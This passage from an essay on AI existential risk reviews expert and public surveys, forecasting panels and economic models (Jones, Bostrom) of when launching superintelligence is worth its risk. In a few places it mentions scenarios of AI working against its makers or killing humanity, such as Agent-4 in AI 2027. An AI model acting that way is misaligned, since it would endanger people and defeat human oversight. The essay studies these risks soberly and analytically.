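These estimates assume no international pause. Alexander thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed one before the point of no return. He still keeps his probability of doom at 20% rather than lowering it to 12%, partly because a pause would mainly postpone the danger, perhaps for centuries, and that probability doesn't reflect delay. The delay matters a great deal for how much good AI does first, because a 30-year pause would give a generation time to benefit from existing AI.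 However, he also puts the chance that humanity destroys itself in some other way during those years at about 15%.

Alexander gives a 50% chance of a warning shot before the point of no return. By this he means an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the arrival of Covid. The July 2026 break-ins fell far short of that. If warnings were equally common in good and bad futures, the chance of an AI eliminating humanity without one would be 10%. But he thinks warnings make successful safety work more likely, so they should be less common in bad futures and the chance should be between 10% and 20%.

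### AI researchers in 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. Grace and colleagues asked them to imagine AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

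In the survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance. This group made up about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 = 33%) and more than half of the 58% who gave extremely bad outcomes at least that chance. Among pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

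Respondents expected human-level AI to bring large changes, but probably not immediately. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after such AI existed, and an 80% chance after thirty years. The median chance of AI vastly better than people at every profession was 10% after two years and 60% after thirty. If the respondents are right, a catastrophe that required this vastly better AI would probably come many years after AI had become extremely useful.

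The answers depended on the wording. Respondents asked how likely human-level AI was by certain years gave answers that implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Those asked for the year by which it was 50% likely gave answers that implied 17 years. When asked directly about extinction or permanent loss of power, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on which of three versions of the question they saw. Only 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance when they divided 100% probability among the five outcomes.

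About 15% of the invited researchers took part. Grace and colleagues offered payment, revealed little about the subject beforehand, and found no sign that respondents differed much from those who did not reply. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. That makes it unlikely that campaigners dominated the survey, but also means most answers were quick guesses. Respondents who had thought more about the risks rated extremely bad outcomes as more likely.

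The survey is also out of date. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, but AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey. There is a newer survey from 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed the results as "coming soon".

Survey results can depend far more on who answers than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Their median estimate before the event of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent loss of power was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to nearly the same question in 2023. Two more years of AI progress might explain some of the difference, but people who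 are already worried are also more likely to attend such a discussion.

### One panel's forecasts of risks and benefits

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of several hundred AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting events) and members of the public. In the summer of 2026, it asked about risks in one round and benefits in the next. It described two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work.

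The median expert forecasts below come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (about 2.5 million in 2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
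| American life expectancy in 2100 (79 years now) | 85 years | 95 years |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid world, about half of the century's risk comes after 2050, at least 20 years after AI has overtaken the best humans. These experts therefore seem to expect that even if AI eventually kills a large part of humanity, people will probably get decades of benefits first. This is a rough inference, since the median answers to different questions may come from different people. The forecasts also cover when people would die rather than when the catastrophe would become unavoidable, and they exclude permanent loss of control in which few people die.

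Shortening the interval before a catastrophe would reduce the benefits more than proportionally. If the number of lives that rapid progress saves from the three diseases grew steadily from zero in 2030 to 1.15 million a year in 2050, the total over those 20 years would be 11.5 million. A catastrophe in 2040 would limit the total to 2.9 million, about a quarter as many.

The economic forecasts are surprisingly modest. Even in the rapid scenario, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, and gives only a one-in-ten chance of 10% growth or more. Christiano's "slow" takeoff needs about 19% annual growth for four years. Experts who accept that machines can do all work as well as the best humans by 2030, yet expect 5% growth twenty years later, must think that law, politics or a shortage of physical resources will severely limit growth. Some may have found the scenario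 hard to take seriously.

Forecasters expect AI to do even less for how people rate their lives. The world average on a scale from 0 to 10 was 5.44 in 2025, and most groups expect about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040 whether AI progress is slow or rapid. They point out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor Covid changed the average much. Some also think the wealth will go to a few people, or that many will lose their sense of purpose. But since the average barely changed during those crises, it may also fail to reflect real gains, such as more children surviving malaria.

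The median expert expects AGI much later than Alexander does. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert sees an 80% chance of AGI this century, with 2050 as the median date if it arrives. That implies about a 40% chance by 2050, whereas Alexander reaches 50% in 2034. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because the paper's definition requires AGI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

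The institute also asks when most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as asking when it will exist. Such questions are easy to misreport. According to readers' comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, the institute had to correct its account of an earlier result because the question had asked forecasters to predict the panel's later judgement.

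### How accurate the forecasters have been

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less. AI solved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, within a year of the report, sooner than the panel expected. Experts who thought it would most likely take more than 15 years were clearly too cautious, but one early success does not show that the 60% forecast was wrong, since an event with a 60% chance should usually happen.

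The panel made a similar mistake about software. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour programming tasks in 2030, while superforecasters expected this in 2028. Before the survey closed, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks of just over three hours at that success rate. Getting from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, or five to six months at the rates METR has measured recently.

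People who expect AGI soon have done better on such questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines forecasts by a group of mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. That record is a good reason to listen to them about how fast AI will improve over the next year or two, but test scores do not show whether a very capable AI would attack people.

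In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks the participants' forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. Short-term accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer one group's extinction estimate to the other's.

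### The public and people who build AI

The public is less hopeful about AI than experts are. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a good effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and about 70% of superforecasters. Experts and the public differed most on whether AI would make people better at solving problems, which 73% of experts and 49% of the public expected. About two-thirds of both groups thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers which speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress while 39% chose faster.

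The public is less hopeful about AI than experts are, but also considers a serious AI disaster less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Perhaps experts expect AI to become more powerful, which would make both large benefits and serious harm more likely.

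*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in the summer of 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research, a topic that surveys of the public seldom cover, as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They often feared that progress would accelerate out of public view. If companies kept their best systems for internal research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, the risks could grow for months or years while the public got few of the benefits.

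### Why people disagree

Disagreement about existential risk is mostly about what AI will do, rather than what people want from it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI from 2018 to March 2026. It used language models to break each argument into premises, then compared optimists' and pessimists' arguments to find where each pair first diverged. On existential risk, about 40% of these basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about present facts, and 11% were about values.

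One comparison is between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the dangers are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control superintelligence. Both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether friendly AI systems could help people recover from a failure. If they agreed about gradual progress, four of their other disagreements would disappear.

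This finding calls for some caution because one host chose the guests and language models did most of the analysis, though people checked a sample. Hardly anyone would defend human extinction on a podcast, so guests are also unlikely to disagree openly about values on this subject. But two people who both hate the idea of extinction could still disagree strongly about whether a cure for cancer is worth a 1% risk of it.

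*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, an earlier study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reached much the same conclusion through discussion. It brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Months of discussion barely changed either estimate. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but they expected one of the best they found to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups.

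The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about timing. These sceptics expect a long period in which AI is useful and fairly safe, but not necessarily a good outcome after it.

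Koçak and colleagues hope that disagreements about forecasts will shrink as evidence accumulates. This should happen for questions such as how quickly AI learns to program, but it is less likely for the question that divides LeCun and Yampolskiy, because years of gradual progress would not rule out a later jump. Irving's 50% estimate is also based on the fear of such a jump.

### The order of benefits and catastrophe

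None of these surveys included a direct question about how much AI would improve people's lives *before* a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues asked only about the long run, so respondents who expected extinction would have to call the outcome "extremely bad" whether they expected it next year or after fifty wonderful years. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer by asking one panel about both risks and benefits, but published the medians separately.

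Those medians do not show how much people expect lives to improve before a catastrophe, if one happens. Suppose one expert thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone in 2035, before most new drugs arrive, and a 90% chance of raising American life expectancy to 95 by 2100. A second expert gives the same odds but expects any extinction to come in 2095, after sixty years of steadily improving health. Both would report a 10% risk by 2100 and a median life expectancy of 95. The first might want to delay powerful AI until existing medicines had reached more people, while the second would have much less reason to wait.

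Researchers could separate these views by asking how much longer and healthier lives will have become in the decade before AI kills most people, if it does so this century. Yudkowsky would presumably answer "hardly at all", whereas someone who found *AI 2027* convincing would describe cures for most diseases. Asking the same question about the decade before humanity irreversibly loses control would also show how many people expect the best years to come only after that point.

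## Economic models that weigh the benefits against the risk

Two people can agree on how likely AI is to kill everyone and how much good it will do otherwise, yet disagree about whether to build it, because they differ on how much a better life is worth compared with being alive at all. Economists estimate this tradeoff from how much money people accept for taking small risks of death, for example in dangerous jobs.

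### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and an economics journal published a revised version the next year. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year the AI raises everyone's consumption by a proportion g but also brings a probability δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level, and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

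Suppose a year of life is worth v years of consumption. Running AI for one more year raises consumption in every future year by a fraction g, but carries a probability δ of losing life worth v in each of those years. Running the AI is therefore worthwhile as long as δ × v is less than g, and society should stop when v reaches g/δ.

For Americans, v is now about 6. Economists value preventing the death of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each year of life, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, roughly a sixth as much. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and consuming an extra 10% matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

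Jones takes g = 10% and δ = 1%, so society should stop when v reaches 10. With a risk aversion of 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Then v = 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, after consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or one in three. By comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

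With a risk aversion of 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Here v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Society should therefore run the AI for just 4.5 years, which carries a 4% risk of extinction.

If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so society should not run the AI at all, at either level of risk aversion. The answer changes from "run it" to "don't" when δ passes about 1.7%. Jones made up both values of δ as illustrations, and nobody can measure an annual risk of extinction precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%. The model therefore can't settle whether to run the AI, but it shows which assumptions matter.

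The acceptable risk depends partly on how rich people already are. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of 2.5 and should accept an annual risk of up to 4%. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so they could reasonably accept risks that richer people would refuse. But the formula fails for the very poor, because it implies that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death.

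### Why longer lives count for more than wealth

AI might also help people live longer, so Jones built a second model in which people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy doubles to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for various benefits. The row for longer lives alone follows from Jones's formula, and the other figures are his own.

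| What AI brings if people survive | Risk aversion of about 1 | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Doubled lifespans with ordinary 2% growth | 28% | 26% | 25% |
| Doubled lifespans and 10% growth | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Doubled lifespans and unlimited consumption | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited wealth can only raise wellbeing from 6 to 7, so it cannot justify much risk of losing the original 6. A second century of life has no such ceiling, because each extra year is worth about as much as the years people would lose in a catastrophe. Jones says longer life and existential risk are "in the same units". Economists disagree about risk aversion, but it affects the value of longer lives much less than the value of greater wealth.

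The type of benefit can therefore matter more than its size. At a risk aversion of 2, rapid growth alone would justify up to a 4.9% chance that AI eliminates humanity, while growth and doubled lifespans would justify up to 29%. Scott Alexander estimates the chance at 20%. Someone with his estimate and that level of risk aversion should reject AI that only makes people rich, but accept AI that also doubles their lifespans.

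In Jones's model, caring more about future generations lowers the highest acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but raises it if AI also halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too. With unlimited consumption and a risk aversion of 2, giving the future much more weight lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7% to 3% in the first case and raises it from 30% to 91% in the second.

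This result depends on the assumption that people would never achieve longer lives without AI. If ordinary medicine would double lifespans in two hundred years anyway, AI would lengthen lives only for the few generations born in the meantime. Someone who cared equally about every generation should then accept very little risk for the sake of longer lives.

Jones also leaves out safety research, though he notes that it might be best to wait while the risk is still falling. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds this possibility to the model. The original code contained an error. In the corrected version, from August 2025, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

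### Bostrom's model for people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually if nothing changes. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing.

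In his basic model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly world life expectancy (73 years) minus the typical person's age (a little over 30). He assumes that if superintelligence goes badly, everyone dies at once. If it goes well, he assumes that it stops people from ageing, and everyone has the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

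If the probability of disaster is x, launching superintelligence gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life. This is more than the 40 years they would expect without it as long as x is below 97%. On these assumptions, even someone nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would expect to live longer if a company launched superintelligence tomorrow than if nobody ever did.

This result depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence instead raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67%.

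The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected lifespans far shorter than 1,400 years. They forecast that rapid AI progress would raise American life expectancy in 2100 only from 85 to 95. For a newborn, that gain would justify an immediate risk of death of at most 10.5%, which is close to the 10% risk of catastrophe they gave for rapid progress. The comparison is rough, because their catastrophe could come late in the century and might not kill everyone. Still, these forecasts make going ahead a close decision, rather than the overwhelmingly favorable one it was for Bostrom.

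### How long to wait

Besides launching AI now or never, people could wait while researchers make it safer, though some of those now alive would die in the meantime. Suppose the risk of disaster is 50% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by five percentage points, while about 2.5% of people die, so it is worth waiting. Once the risk is down to 10%, another year lowers it by only one point, and the deaths outweigh the extra safety.

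If m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate afterwards and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). With m₀ = 0.025, m₁ = 0.0007 and r = 0.105, this is about 19%. If the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by a tenth each year, it takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many cases, including this one.

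| Share of the risk that safety research removes each year | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the risk starts high and research reduces it at a moderate speed. A long delay is unnecessary if research is very fast, and if it is very slow, people die waiting for small improvements in safety.

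These numbers can change a lot with small changes in what people value. With a starting risk of 50% and research that removes 1% of it a year, the basic model recommends launching at once. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best delay is 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the model again recommends launching at once. If people also value additional years somewhat less the more years they have, the best delay is 4.4 years. Bostrom advises readers of the online version not to focus too much on the specific numbers.

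Bostrom is more confident about when a pause would help most. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI first exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. In one version of the model, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after AGI and 25% a year for the next twelve, which cuts the risk nearly in half within 16 months. If AGI is five years away and the risk of launching it today would be 50%, the best pause after it arrives is 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that companies should reach AGI quickly, then take their time before using it widely.

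This advice assumes that people can still control the system while they study it. A pause that began only once AGI existed might come too late if the AI was already working against its makers, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. The rapid progress Bostrom hopes for is also a guess. Geoffrey Irving worries that safety methods will stop working once people can't check an AI's work, and if he is right, progress could be slowest at that point.

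Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. Research might move to secret military projects, or a short pause might become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving while nobody trained new models, lifting the pause could cause the kind of sudden jump in capability that a pause is meant to prevent. He prefers that the leading company use its lead to pause for safety work, because that pause would end when a competitor caught up. But he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead, and many of the optimal delays in his model are longer than that.

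### Häggström's objections

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who names Bostrom as one of the strongest influences on his views about AI, was dismayed by this argument. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations and takes no account of what people want or whether they consent.

Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that preventing extinction matters mainly because of the enormous number of people who could live in the future. His new model gives those people no weight. Bostrom says so openly, but Häggström thinks this disclaimer lets him promote a reckless conclusion without taking responsibility for it.

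The effect of this omission depends on how much people gain from superintelligence. Suppose the average person cares as much about humanity surviving after their death as about living another 40 years. If superintelligence raises remaining life from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk falls from 33% to 1 − (40 + 40)/(60 + 40), or 20%. If it raises remaining life to 1,400 years, the limit falls only from 97% to 94%. For the limit to fall to 10% in that case, people would have to care as much about humanity's survival as about 12,200 years of their own lives. Most people probably don't, but someone who gave each future person the same weight as a living one would care far more than that. For such a person, waiting would also do relatively little harm, because future generations can still be born after a delay but not after an extinction.

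Readers raised similar objections under the online version. Bostrom replied to some of them that he does not endorse counting only existing people overall. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethical view, and thinks that part is worth working out separately. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live, since they spend little on the distant future and leave their debts to later generations. One reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

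That reader's distinction is a serious problem for using the model to guide policy. A government that spends little on people in the year 2500 may still care a great deal whether anyone is alive then. Jones acknowledges a similar gap in his own model. It treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people feel that extinction is worse.

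Häggström objects that people want more than a long and pleasant life. He thinks that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, they would not name even 1% and would find the question crazy. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom partly agrees, writing that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, although it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom makes a fairly mild allowance for this reluctance, based on studies of choices about ordinary lifespans. Those studies are weak evidence of what people would risk for a thousand years.

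Bostrom considers people's concern for their families. A grandmother might want to delay superintelligence for the sake of her grandchildren, who have many years to lose, but they might want to hurry it for her sake. He expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. This seems reasonable for relatives who are alive now, but it leaves out the hope of having grandchildren one day, which a catastrophe would also destroy.

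Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replied to a related complaint by saying that the patient still decides whether to have surgery, and that an analysis of the risks can inform that decision whoever makes it. He also expects that the people or institutions that decide about AI will not be the most legitimate ones, so he wants to know how others could influence them.

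Bostrom's own formula shows why consent matters. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth a year. Someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait almost thirteen years. No launch date suits both, and a calculation based on the average person does not show this conflict. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off, including the old and the sick, favours an earlier date. A young person could reply that someone who has already lived eighty years should not risk everyone else's chance to live that long. Bostrom rejects a version of this reply because old people restored to health would have as much to look forward to as the young.

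### The value of good years before a catastrophe

None of these models includes the benefit of good years between launch and catastrophe. In Jones's simple model, all the growth and risk arrive at once, so a society that runs its AI for 40 years and is unlucky gets nothing, rather than decades of rising wealth followed by extinction. His second model and Bostrom's put the whole risk on the first day. They therefore fit Yudkowsky's expectation of sudden death better than they fit the scenario in *AI 2027*, in which people first have about two years of luxury.

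Both models can be changed to allow for the years before a catastrophe. Suppose that in Jones's second model the catastrophe comes ten years after people adopt the AI, and that they enjoy its benefits until then. With a risk aversion of 2 and no change in lifespans, the highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 5.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises from 29% to 33%. In the version of Bostrom's model where superintelligence raises remaining life from 40 years to 60, a ten-year delay before the catastrophe raises the limit from 33% to about 40%.

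These changes are small for ten wonderful years, and most of the increase comes from dying later. With a risk aversion of 2, a year with unlimited wealth scores 7 and an ordinary American year scores 6, so ten years of unlimited wealth are worth less than twelve ordinary years. By this measure, two years of luxury like those in *AI 2027* are worth only about two years and four months of ordinary life. They would be worth far more to someone in severe poverty, or to someone whose illness the AI cured.

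Timing matters much more if the catastrophe comes decades later. Someone who would otherwise live another 40 years loses nothing personally from an extinction 41 years away, and might gain 41 very good years. The whole loss falls on younger people and those not yet born. A slow catastrophe of the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe can therefore look almost harmless in a model that counts only people alive today, and Häggström's first objection is strongest in this case.

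Benefits that arrive *before* anyone launches superintelligence, by contrast, lower the highest acceptable risk of launching, because people then have more to lose. Suppose ordinary AI improves medicine enough to raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 50. If superintelligence would still raise it to 60, the gain from launching shrinks to ten years, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 33% to 1 − 50/60, or 17%. If the new medicines also added ten years to life after superintelligence, making it 70, the limit would fall only to 29%.

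With a prize of 1,400 years, the same improvement lowers the limit on acceptable risk only slightly, from 97.1% to 96.4%, but it has more effect on the timing of a launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from 9.4 years to 11.2, because fewer people die during the wait. In a more extreme example from Bostrom, if people became confident that medicine would cut the death rate from ageing by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence and lose fewer lives than in ten years at today's rates.

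Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence will do this soon, because trials and adoption take a long time. He thinks that if the death rate changes suddenly around the time AGI arrives, it is more likely to rise, for example because someone has used AI to help make a biological weapon. A higher death rate would favour a shorter pause. Trials of AI in medicine so far also show no sign of a ten-year gain in life expectancy.

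Early benefits are therefore a reason to wait if people can have them without the dangerous AI, and a reason to accept somewhat more risk if they can't. AI-assisted breast screening doesn't require the dangerous AI, since it works with software that could never threaten anyone. The cures in *AI 2027* do require it, because Agent-5 invents them. Drugs designed by AI a little better than today's might or might not, depending on whether companies can build such AI without also speeding up the research that leads to superintelligence.
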